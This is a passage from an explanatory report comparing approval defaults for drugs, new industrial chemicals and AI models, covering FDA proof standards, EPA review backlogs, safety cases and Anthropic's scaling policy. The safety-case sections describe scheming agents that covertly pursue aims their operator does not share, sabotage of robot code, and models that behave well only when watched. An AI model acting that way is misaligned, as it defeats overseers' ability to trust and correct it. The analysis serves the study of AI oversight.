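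Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so reclassifying a few warnings can change the result noticeably. The comparison also does not prove that haste caused the problems, because drugs that took reviewers until the last weeks may already have been riskier. But it is consistent with the suspicion that a target date can make approval more likely at a default-halt gate, even though the agency is allowed to let the date pass.

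### A standard of proof for each disease

The FDA could also keep default halt and change how much evidence it demands. Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance that a drug with no benefit passes. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated what chance would minimise the expected harm for 25 deadly diseases.

The analysis assumed that a drug had an even chance, before the trial, of working or of having only side effects. The harm of approving a useless drug was set at 0.07 per patient for every disease, on a scale where death counts as 1. The harm of rejecting an effective drug depended on how much death and disability the disease causes with existing treatments, and was 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. Wrongly rejecting a drug was therefore about ten times as bad as wrongly approving one for pancreatic cancer,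 but less bad for prostate cancer.

In the published version, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) put the optimal chance of approving an ineffective drug at 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. The conventional 2.5% is therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer. In the working paper, they also recommended about 1,000 patients in each trial group for pancreatic cancer and 2,400 for prostate cancer. The pancreatic cancer trial is smaller because a longer wait does more harm when patients have no good alternative.

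These results follow from the cost-ratio reasoning described earlier, but they assume that the approval standard doesn't affect which drugs companies test. At a level of 24% or more, well above Tetenov's deterrent level of 14.9%, the maker of a typical useless drug could expect to profit by running a trial in the hope that the drug would pass by chance. If many companies did this, the calculation's assumption of even odds would no longer hold, and the best standard would be stricter.

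In January 2026 the FDA issued guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. It no longer insists on the conventional limit on the rate of false passes when a trial formally uses earlier evidence. But *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that the first method the guidance proposes for setting a trial's success criteria is to calibrate them to that limit.

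### How far the comparison with AI goes

The division between drug trials and sales is much like the one between AI previews and general release. If a preview is small and the developer can end it, letting it proceed unless someone quickly objects may provide enough protection. But distribution before general release can be wide, as when Merrell gave thalidomide to 1,000 doctors. An AI preview stays small only if the developer controls who has access and records what they do with it.

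Consent is a weaker justification for AI releases than for drug trials, where the main risk falls on volunteers who have agreed to it. Someone who uses a model to attack a computer network harms people who never agreed to the risk. The FDA requires written authorisation before a trial on patients who cannot consent. By the same reasoning, even a small preview should wait for clearance if the model could seriously harm outsiders.

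Drug trials also measure something close to the outcome that matters. Researchers can give a cancer drug to 1,000 patients and count how many survive. Nobody can ethically run the equivalent trial for a biological attack, so AI testers must rely on proxies. Proposals for a drug-style regulator for AI often borrow the FDA's default, but the FDA's standard of proof depends on evidence that AI developers usually cannot produce.

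An approved drug also keeps the same active ingredient for decades, so evidence from the original trials remains relevant and experience with patients adds to it. AI developers retrain their models, connect them to new tools and change their filters, and users discover new ways to draw out the models' abilities. An AI regulator would have to decide which of these changes require a new review. Developers might put off useful safety fixes if every change required one, but if none did, the approval would soon apply to a system that nobody had tested.

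## New industrial chemicals in the United States before and after 2016

In 2016 the United States reversed the default for new industrial chemicals, much as it had for medicines in 1962. Before 2016, a company could give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days' notice and start production if the agency did nothing. The company now has to wait until the EPA makes a finding about the chemical's risk. The agency has rarely done so within 90 days, and by May 2026 most of the chemicals under review had been waiting for more than a year.

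### Ninety days' notice

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 covers products such as solvents, plastics and coatings. Under its original rules, which appear in the U.S. Code's *Manufacturing and processing notices* (2011), a company had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before making a new chemical. The company had to submit the health and environmental data it already held but usually did not have to run tests.

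To restrict a chemical because data were missing, the EPA also had to find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that the company would make a lot of it and expose people or the environment to substantial amounts. If the company objected to a proposed order, the agency had to ask a court for an injunction. *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* points out that the Act also limited the agency's power to collect data on chemicals.

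Missing data therefore favoured the applicant, which had little reason to run a test that might give the agency grounds to act.

Companies filed 40,151 of these notices between 1979 and June 2016, according to the EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*. About 4% led to an order restricting the chemical, and companies withdrew another 5% when they expected the agency to act. The EPA let the chemical through in a further 4% of cases but required a new notice before anyone put it to certain other uses. The EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* gives a somewhat higher figure for the agency's involvement, reporting risk determinations on about 20% of submissions. The agency "dropped" the other 80% from review and allowed them onto the market. These totals do not show whether reviewers dropped a chemical because they saw no danger or because they lacked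 the data to see one.

### What Congress changed

The 2016 amendments, which took effect on 22 June of that year, require the EPA to review every notice and reach a finding. Under the current U.S. Code, the agency must ignore costs and choose among these outcomes:

- The chemical presents an unreasonable risk. The EPA must ban or limit it as far as necessary to protect people and the environment.
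- The EPA has too little information for a reasoned evaluation, or the chemical may present an unreasonable risk, or production and exposure will be substantial. The EPA must issue an order that bans or limits the chemical, and the company may start production only on the order's terms.
- The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk. The company may start at once, even if the 90 days are not over.

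The EPA can extend the 90-day review period by up to 90 more days for good cause. If it still has not made a finding by then, it must refund the company's fee and finish the review, and the company must wait until the review is done. The agency can keep the fee if the company withheld required information or unduly delayed the process.

A missed deadline therefore stops production completely, while a lack of data leads to an order, which usually lets the company sell the chemical under restrictions. By 1 November 2025 the EPA had completed 2,357 notices under the new law. It let 34% through without restrictions and 45% with them, and companies withdrew 21%. The EPA barred only 23 chemicals, either outright or until the company had done more tests, and a federal appeals court later cancelled nine of those orders.

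Missing data now count against the applicant, but the applicant does not always have a strong reason to run tests. A company that can sell its product under mild restrictions will pay for tests only if the order requires them or if it expects that good results would lift a restriction that costs more than the tests.

### How the queue grew

The EPA applied the new law to notices it was already reviewing. *EPA Confirms It Will Regulate Most New Chemicals*, an article from the law firm Wiley, reports that the agency restarted 334 reviews and had about 600 submissions in its queue by January 2017. The agency later cut the backlog to about 150, but it grew again.

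The EPA estimates that having to make a finding on every notice increased its workload about fivefold. The number of findings it makes seems to have changed much less. From fiscal 2010 to 2015, companies filed roughly 600 notices a year, so findings on 20% of them would have come to about 120 a year. In fiscal 2025, the agency completed 148 notices, including 20 that companies had withdrawn, which leaves 128 findings. Before 2016, chemicals that the agency had no time to assess fully could go to market, but now they have to wait.

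The agency received 175 valid notices in fiscal 2025, more than it completed. On 1 November 2025 it had 446 under review, which would take about three years to complete at that year's pace even if no more arrived. The agency was not responsible for all of the delay, since for 144 of these notices it was waiting for a company to supply information or sign an order.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2023 that the EPA had typically met the 90-day deadline for less than 10% of the reviews it completed from 2017 to 2022. GAO also found that the agency struggled to recruit and develop the staff it needed. The EPA's inspector general found that the agency had too few staff to review new chemicals on time, according to Chemical Processing's *Inspector General Report Exposes EPA's Resource Shortfall in TSCA Review Process*. The EPA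 drafted a plan to improve the program but did not identify the resources the plan would need, according to GAO's *EPA's New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety if Better Managed*.

Review times also depend on who can pause the review period. In an October 2016 report, the EPA described companies that had "voluntarily suspended" the period and agreed to suspend it again while the agency developed or negotiated orders. A company may have little choice, since refusing could mean a stricter order based on the information already in the file. As with the thalidomide application, a legal deadline does little to limit a review when the agency can have it paused.

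### The complaint about safer substitutes

The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, tracks overdue reviews. It reported in *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) that 416 of 453 new chemicals were past the 90-day deadline on 28 May 2026, and 307 had been waiting for more than a year. According to Manufacturing Dive, the council's chief executive told Congress that 70% of the members it surveyed had chosen to introduce products outside the United States because of problems with EPA reviews.

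Supporters of a 2026 bill to change the law also argue, in an opening statement published by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, that missed deadlines slow the move to safer alternatives. An older chemical can stay on sale while the EPA decides whether to restrict it, so holding back a less toxic replacement prolongs people's exposure to the older one. The loss from a false hold, D in the cutoff formula, then includes harm to health as well as lost sales. The argument is sound for a true substitute, but the council's totals do not show how many of the 453 chemicals were safer than the products they would replace.

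Companies also file fewer standard premanufacture notices, down from 589 in fiscal 2015 to 152 in fiscal 2025. The council blames uncertainty about review times. However, the sharpest fall, from 371 to 178, came in fiscal 2019, more than two years after the law changed, so there were probably other causes too. As with Peltzman's count of new drugs, we cannot tell from the totals whether the missing chemicals would have been useful, dangerous or both.

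### A standard that moved

Environmental groups have the opposite complaint, that the EPA approves chemicals too readily. The agency's results have varied greatly from year to year:

| Fiscal year | Notices completed | Allowed without restrictions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 485 | 80 | 16% |
| 2018 | 262 | 42 | 16% |
| 2019 | 402 | 267 | 66% |
| 2020 | 319 | 177 | 55% |
| 2021 | 184 | 79 | 43% |
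| 2022 | 147 | 34 | 23% |
| 2023 | 145 | 20 | 14% |
| 2024 | 216 | 40 | 19% |
| 2025 | 148 | 27 | 18% |

Congress did not amend the required findings during these years, but the EPA changed how it applied them. In one decision, the agency found a chemical "not likely" to pose an unreasonable risk even though it had identified hazards to health and the environment. In nearly all earlier cases under the new law, it had made that finding only when both kinds of hazard were low. Industry lawyers writing in Bloomberg Environment welcomed the decision and considered the new approach closer to the text of the law, which tells the agency not to "impede unduly" technological innovation.

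The jump in 2019 may overstate the change, because the EPA can allow a chemical without restrictions and still require a new notice for other uses. But the agency's treatment of small quantities also varied. A company that makes no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year can apply for an exemption from the full review. The EPA is supposed to decide on these applications within 30 days. It denied none of the 309 applications it completed in fiscal 2019, but 119 of 304 in fiscal 2022.

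The backlog is a plausible reason for the more lenient decisions of 2019, since approving a chemical is quicker than negotiating an order. The figures alone don't show whether the cause was the backlog, a change in policy or a change in the chemicals that companies submitted. An overloaded reviewer can also save time by being strict. When the EPA worked through its first backlog in 2017, it attached an order or a rule on new uses to about 90% of the chemicals that completed review, by Wiley's count.

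The charge of easy approval fits 2019 and 2020 better than 2026. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) counted only 13 "not likely" findings in the first part of the year. Approvals still lead to lawsuits. In August 2026, two groups challenged the EPA's approval of two new chemicals for making semiconductors in a federal appeals court (Bergeson, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*, 2026).

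### Attempts to shorten the queue

The EPA has tried to speed up some reviews, and in August 2025 it announced that it had completed risk assessments for 106 low-volume exemptions in two months. The queue soon grew again, and the agency had 137 exemption applications under review on 1 November, compared with 119 on 1 June. It also began to prioritise some chemicals for data centres, which makes other applicants wait longer unless the agency adds staff.

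The U.S. Chamber of Commerce went further in its *Comments on Reforms to TSCA*, suggesting that Congress consider "deemed approvals" when the EPA fails to act. This would restore default proceed for missed deadlines.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would keep default halt for missed deadlines but make it harder for the agency to restrict a chemical:

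| Situation | 1976 law | Since 2016 | House draft, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The EPA misses the deadline | The company may start | The company must wait and gets its fee back | The same, but the head of the EPA must explain the delay in writing |
| Data are missing, with no sign of risk or heavy exposure | The EPA cannot issue an order | The EPA must issue an order | The EPA cannot issue an order |
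| Data are missing and the chemical may present an unreasonable risk | The EPA may issue an order | The EPA must issue an order | The EPA may issue an order, but only if the harm is more likely than not |

The usual civil standard of proof, "more likely than not", is hard to meet for a chemical with few data, because less testing makes it harder to show that harm is probable. Under that standard, missing data would again favour the company, even though it would still need a finding before it could start.

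The draft would also let the EPA exempt a chemical that a regulator in another developed country has approved, and would require the agency to presume that the approved uses are safe unless someone showed otherwise. According to Hill Heat (2026), only the company, not the EPA, could ask to suspend a review, for at most 180 days.

A Senate draft followed in February, with a tiered review process and a definition of "unreasonable risk" (E&E News, *Capito releases draft TSCA reform bill*, 2026). Environmental groups opposed both drafts, saying they would create loopholes and fast-track dangerous chemicals (The New Lede, *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks*, 2026). Democrats on the Senate committee objected at a hearing that the EPA lacked the staff to carry out any overhaul (Bloomberg Government, *Republicans Deride 'Burdensome' EPA Chemicals Safety Reviews*,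 2026).

Congress passed neither draft before the November elections, nor did it settle the program's funding. Company fees pay for roughly a quarter of the program, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate EPW Committee Examines Draft TSCA Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act* (2026). In September, Congress extended the EPA's power to charge these fees, but only until 11 December 2026 (Bergeson, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). After Democrats won both chambers, Aidala, in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026), thought the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but would probably not make larger changes to the law.

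### Reviewer capacity at an AI gate

A default-halt gate for AI models would need enough reviewers to keep up with submissions. Suppose an office can review 12 models a year and developers submit 15. After two years, six models are waiting, and a new submission waits about six months for review. A solvent may still be worth selling after such a delay, but a stronger model may have replaced an AI model by then. The delay would then have the same effect on the developer as a refusal, even though nobody had found anything wrong with the model.

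The office could clear its queue by hiring reviewers, by accepting weaker evidence or by releasing models under standard restrictions without studying each one closely. Hiring takes money and time, and AI evaluators are scarce. The office could do either of the other two immediately, without changing the written default. To tell whether the gate still worked, outsiders would therefore need yearly figures on staff, waiting times and the share of models cleared, like those the EPA publishes for chemicals. A time limit, such as the 30-day window in the US government's 2026 reviews of AI models, does not remove the need for reviewers.

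## The argument over who must prove what about AI

American law puts the burden of proof for a new drug or chemical on the applicant. People still disagree about who should carry it for AI models. Both sides can accept that test results are often inconclusive. Supporters of default halt say that in such cases the developer should produce better evidence before release. Supporters of default proceed reply that some of the evidence will come only from use, and that people go without the model's benefits while they wait.

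### Why a clean test may not be enough

A clean result is weak evidence of safety if the test would probably have missed the danger, for example because an outside tester had little time and limited access. Under default proceed, the release goes ahead unless the tester finds a problem, so the developer benefits from a weak test.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) would put the burden of proof on the developer. A regulator would list the serious risks and set a limit for each, and the developer would have to show that its activities keep each risk below its limit. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a global security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock from automation. It gives no time period for these figures, although a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year is very different from the same risk per release.

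Other dangerous industries already place the burden of proof on developers. Designers of American nuclear reactors must show that they expect damage to the core less than once in 10,000 years. Wasil and colleagues also quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Seals on earlier flights had eroded in ways the design did not allow for, and Feynman argued that the success of those flights did not guarantee the safety of the next one, because nobody fully understood the erosion. By the same reasoning, a run of harmless AI releases is weak evidence that the next will be safe if nobody understands why the models behaved well.

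The developer could offer evidence about a model's outputs, internal workings or training. For example, to test its tools for reading a model's internals, the developer could train two models that give identical answers, one of which follows instructions only when it infers that someone is watching. The tools would have to tell the two apart. The regulator could also look at the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans.

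Critics object that nobody knows how to prove a model safe, so requiring proof amounts to a ban. Supporters usually reply that a regulator can put the burden of proof on the developer without asking for certainty. That reply works only if the regulator picks a standard that some useful model could meet. Wasil and colleagues conceded in 2024 that research on model internals had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a developer's argument that its model is safe.

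### Four kinds of safety argument

The most developed proposal for what a developer should submit is the safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that engineers turned to safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics argued that following fixed design rules did not make companies think through the safety of the whole system. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe unless the developer argues convincingly that it is safe, so a gate that requires a safety case is a default-halt gate.

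Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments into four kinds. A bank deciding whether to trust a clerk near the vault could reason in similar ways:

- Inability: the clerk could not open the vault even if left alone with it. For an AI model, testers work out how someone could cause a catastrophe with it, choose easier tasks that any such plan would require, and show that the model fails them even after training on those tasks.
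- Control: the clerk could open the vault, but guards and cameras would prevent a theft. The developer assumes that the model or its users will try their best plan, and shows that monitoring and other restrictions would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: the clerk could get away with theft but is honest. The developer shows that the model behaves well across a wide range of situations and will continue to do so in use.
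- Deference: the bank relies on an adviser who knows the clerk better than the managers do. The developer shows that an AI adviser judges safety at least as reliably as people do, and then relies on its verdict about other models.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models become more powerful. Each kind of argument has a typical weakness. An inability argument fails if attackers are better than the testers at drawing out the model's capabilities. A control argument fails if the model or a user finds a plan that the testers missed. A trustworthiness argument has to cover rare inputs absent from testing and models that behave well only until they see a good opportunity to misbehave. A deference argument first requires a trustworthiness argument for the adviser.

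Clymer and colleagues rated 16 arguments on whether developers could make them soon, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would still work for very powerful models. No argument got full marks on all three criteria. One of the three highest-rated arguments relies on reading the reasoning that a model writes out. This method is becoming less dependable, as Taylor and colleagues reported for AISI.

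Some engineers argue that safety cases give false assurance because adequate ones are very hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. They also say that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous abilities.

### A trial safety case for a coding agent

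Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried the method on an invented decision. RobotCorp, a fictional company that makes robots that work beside people in factories and laboratories, wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write some of its software. A team of four spent 12 weeks on the project, playing both the experts who write the safety case and the person who has to decide.

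The main claim was that the agent had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm meant a loss of more than $10 million, any death or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products the agent helped write. RobotCorp could not establish this from experience because, by the rule of three, it would have needed about 30,000 three-month periods without such harm. Instead, it had to divide the risk into parts and argue about each one.

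The team allotted half of the permitted 1 in 10,000 risk to malicious people and a quarter to mistakes by the agent. The last quarter, or 1 in 40,000, was for scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues an aim that RobotCorp does not share. The team addressed only scheming in its argument and left the other three quarters of the permitted risk to separate safety cases.

A scheming agent could sabotage the robots' code or act directly on the company's own systems. Against sabotage, the team proposed three lines of defence:

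- The agent lacks the ability to sabotage code undetected.
- Physical limits on the robots prevent injuries even if the code is bad.
- Checks catch harmful code before it enters the product. Every change must match an approved request, several automated tools examine it, and two people review safety-relevant changes without first seeing the agent's explanation.

The calculation depends on these defences failing for different reasons. Suppose the agent makes one attempt at sabotage, and the code checks and the physical limits each fail once in 200 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 40,000 attempts, which is exactly the highest rate allowed. But if the physical limits also fail in a tenth of the cases where the code checks fail, sabotage succeeds once in 2,000 attempts, which is 20 times the allowed rate.

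The team did not establish its claim. It borrowed the inability argument from a safety case that Google DeepMind wrote for using the model inside Google, under Google's oversight. RobotCorp would get the model without that oversight. The evidence for the new code checks was still "to be gathered", nobody had derived the figure of 1 in 10,000, and 17 of the 18 objections in the team's summary remained unresolved. The draft also allocated the entire 1 in 40,000 to sabotaged code, leaving nothing for direct attacks on company systems.

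The team therefore changed the decision from whether RobotCorp should deploy the agent to whether it should pay for more controls and evidence. A default-halt gate should treat an inconclusive case this way, although the team did not compare the cost of that work with the benefits of using the agent. The team aimed to try out a method in a short time, so the result doesn't show that a real company with more staff would also fail. Barrett and colleagues do conclude that inability arguments will probably stop working for the most capable models, and that developers should give customers safety evidence they can build on.

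### The case for letting releases proceed

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, popularised the term "permissionless innovation" in a 2014 book of that name. Under this approach, people may try a new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. Society deals with other problems as they appear, through courts, competition and existing laws. Thierer argues that basing policy on the worst possible outcomes prevents the best ones.

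Lawsuits and fines work well when a company can pay for the damage it does. They deter much less when the damage could exceed everything the company owns, since it cannot lose more than that. Someone arguing against a release may also need evidence that only the developer has.

Thierer mainly argues against the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A strong version, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin, places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

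Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including delay. Blocking nuclear power, for example, may lead to more pollution from coal. If any action that might cause harm needs proof of safety, so does the decision to block it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice some risks and ignore others.

Under this objection, an AI regulator has to count the illnesses that a model it holds back might have helped to cure, or the software flaws the model might have found. The objection does not show that these losses equal the harm the model might do if released. Sunstein accepts a narrower form of precaution against catastrophes, and a default-halt gate is compatible with that if the regulator compares both kinds of loss when setting the standard of proof.

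In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour resilience over restrictions on who can have powerful models. A model asked to write a persuasive email usually has no information about whether the email will be used for marketing or phishing. Email filters and bank security checks can stop phishing whichever model wrote the message, even one from a developer that ignores the rules, but restricting access can fail as soon as one capable model is available without restrictions.

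Resilience takes time to build, however. Landolt and colleagues' model of the race to find software flaws suggested that defenders gain from getting a new system first. Briefly delaying the public release could give them that time, so resilience and a gate can support each other.

OpenAI made a different argument for early release in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). It said that developers should deploy successively more powerful systems because theory often fails to predict what happens in practice. Gradual release would let people adjust while the stakes are fairly low, and developers wouldn't have just one chance to get a very powerful system right. OpenAI has a commercial interest in releasing models, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Whether it holds depends on how people learn about harm, which economists have since tried to model.

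### Two models of learning

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy that can switch to a new technology one sector at a time. The technology makes output grow faster but may lead to a disaster, after which some of the sectors using it cannot switch back. A sector should switch when:

Today's gain > chance that the disaster strikes now × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck.

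Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors using the technology then cannot stop using it. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best policy takes about 40 years to reach full adoption.

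If the technology improves faster, full adoption takes longer, almost 60 years. This is because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and the value of its long-term growth makes a short delay matter less.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. In the 40-year case, the formula implies that no sector should switch for about the first 18 years. Part of that delay arises because AI starts out no more productive than the old technology, so early users would gain very little. Acemoglu and Lensman say the right values are hugely uncertain.

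They also assume that people learn at the same speed however much they use the technology, so a country that uses no AI finds out about the disaster as quickly as one that uses it everywhere. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and assumes instead that people discover harm only through use. In this model, if AI is harmful, using it at 40% of its full scale gives a 40% chance of discovering this before the next decision.

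Suppose AI at full scale brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 5 in each. Suppose also that the second period counts 90% as much as the first. If nobody could learn anything, using AI would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below 20%.

Now suppose the chance that AI is harmful is 30% and people learn from use. Full use in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 5, or −0.5, but everyone then knows whether AI is harmful. There is a 70% chance that it is safe and people continue to use it, which adds 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63. The total is 0.13, so it is worth accepting an expected loss at first to learn. If people couldn't stop using a harmful AI, the same choice would have an expected value of −0.95.

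The table shows the best amount of use in the first period under each assumption. For lab learning, the assumed chance that research exposes a harmful AI before the second period is 50%.

| How people learn | Can they stop later? | 18% chance of harm | 22% chance of harm | 30% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From use | Yes | Full | Full | Full |
| From use | No | 58% | 44% | None |
| From research alone | Yes | Full | None | None |
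| From research alone | No | None | None | None |

Acemoglu and Lensman's economy is closest to the bottom row, and OpenAI's argument for gradual release assumes conditions like those in the top row. The two models therefore differ mainly in whether they assume people can discover the harm without using the technology. In Gans's model, when nobody can reverse the decision, learning from use makes an optimist more cautious and a moderate pessimist bolder, so at 18% and 22% both should start with about half. Gans's result therefore doesn't support speed in every case.

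If the possible damage were 100 instead of 5, full use would be worthwhile only when the chance of harm was below about 1.9%, even if people could stop using the model. Learning from use would raise the cutoff from 1% to that level, but not enough to justify releasing a model with a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe.

### Whether the evidence can come before release

Who should have to prove what probably depends on the harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, mentions misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as harms that are hard to assess without real use. A laboratory study might show that students cheat with a chatbot, but not how schools will change their exams in response. Gans thinks laboratory studies work better when the process they examine stays the same outside the laboratory, as it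 often does for drugs and building materials.

Help with making a biological weapon is closer to the second group. Before a model's release, researchers can measure whether it helps novices with laboratory work, as Hong and colleagues did, although their result was inconclusive. Waiting for real use to settle the question would mean waiting for an attack. A year without a known attack after release would not settle it either, because attacks are rare and people who plan them hide what they are doing.

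Even good evidence needs someone independent to judge it. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) criticises company safety policies because developers set the thresholds and also judge whether their own safeguards are sufficient. Meta, for example, commits to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but decides for itself what is acceptable. In Singhal's view, laws that require companies to publish and follow such policies reinforce this arrangement.

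Letting developers judge their own evidence is a problem for default halt as much as for default proceed, because giving the developer the burden of proof achieves little if the developer also decides whether it has met that burden. But developers know their systems best, and Buhl and colleagues see the freedom to choose methods that suit each model as an advantage of safety cases. Under Wasil and colleagues' proposal, developers could keep that freedom while a regulator set the limits. Clymer and colleagues also recommend that reviewers read each safety case alongside a "risk case" that argues against the release.

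### Whether anyone can reverse the harm

OpenAI's argument for gradual release assumes that people can correct their mistakes. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) doubts that this will hold for AI systems more powerful than people, because losing control of one would be irreversible and probably catastrophic. The paper, which plans for a hypothetical US government project, recommends checkpoints where development stops until the team has made an affirmative safety case.

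Supporters of gradual release can answer that small steps make each mistake smaller. That is true if dangerous abilities grow gradually and if lessons from weaker models still apply to stronger ones. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that abilities can emerge suddenly and surprise even the developers. A company could then take a step that looks as small as previous ones but is much more dangerous.

Withdrawing a model may also fail to reverse its effects. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to stop using language models even after it became clear that the models harm learning. The harm would be much smaller than a catastrophe but still hard to undo. A gate should therefore account for what users will come to depend on, as well as whether the developer can switch the model off.

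### Whether waiting helps careless developers

If a careful developer waits, a less careful one may win its customers and take the lead. Some people therefore worry that a strict gate would make AI more dangerous by slowing only those who obey it.

Whether waiting reduces the danger when a rival goes ahead depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a careful developer's model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless rival's model has an independent 3% chance. If both companies release their models, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 4%. If only the rival does, the chance falls to 3%, even though the rival gains the customers.

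The careful developer's release would offset the risk it adds only if it reduced the rival's risk from 3% to about 2%. That could happen if customers came to expect better safeguards, or if the profits paid for safety research that the rival also used. But the release could instead make the rival hurry and test less.

The argument for releasing is stronger when the harm grows with the number of users, as it does with bad medical advice. Each person who switches from the careless developer's model to the careful developer's is then better off, and a hold prevents that switch.

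A law that applies to every developer in a market removes much of the advantage of being careless. It can't stop foreign developers from improving their models or recall weights that anyone can download. A government would have to estimate how far behind these foreign and downloadable models are, since a six-month hold has very different effects when a foreign rival is one month behind than when it is two years behind.

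### Commitments with conditions and permissions that expire

Some proposals try to avoid choosing one default for every model. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky describes promises that take effect only when a model reaches a certain ability. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon, the developer would delay its release until safeguards could reliably prevent this. People who disagree about how soon such a model will appear can still agree on the promise, because it requires little of the developer until then.

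An if-then commitment still needs a default for inconclusive tests. Under the wording "If tests show that the model has the ability", the developer can proceed when the tests are unclear, but under "Unless tests rule out the ability", it must wait. The choice between these wordings became important in Anthropic's safety policy, which the company built on if-then commitments.

Another option is a permission that expires. Clymer and colleagues define a safety case for a fixed period, the "deployment window". The developer needs a new assessment to extend it, and auditors can revoke the approval earlier if new evidence undermines the argument. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case with a margin for one year of expected improvements in how people use the model, after which the developer must write a new one. RobotCorp's safety case would have lasted three months, and after any update the agent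 could not have added code until it passed the checks again.

When a permission expires, halting becomes the default again, so a regulator does not have to prove that the model has become dangerous. Expiry also adds to reviewers' work, since an office that can do 12 reviews a year could supervise only three models if each permission lasted three months. By renewal, reviewers may also treat continued use as the status quo.

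Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two ways of learning in one model and arrive at a middle course. The regulator caps the scale of the technology, such as how widely a company may deploy it, and adjusts the cap as information arrives from use or the passage of time. The company may go as slowly as it likes within the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that this rule gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know exactly what the company knows or how much it stands to gain.

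A speed limit combines both defaults, since the company may proceed up to the cap and must halt there until the regulator raises it. If the regulator has too few staff to update the cap, the company has to wait, much as chemical makers wait for the EPA. The cap also works only if the regulator can enforce it, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights.

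## Anthropic's promise to pause unless danger could be ruled out

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other AI company had a policy of this kind, and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The early versions consisted mainly of if-then commitments to put stronger safeguards in place, or pause, when a model reached a capability threshold. These commitments proved hard to apply when it was unclear whether a model had reached a threshold.

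### The pause and its exceptions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 added stricter protection against misuse and theft. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the central promise of the policy's first version, that Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to provide the safeguards.

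The promise always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how it widened. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2, in October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. This exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the pause was unconditional.

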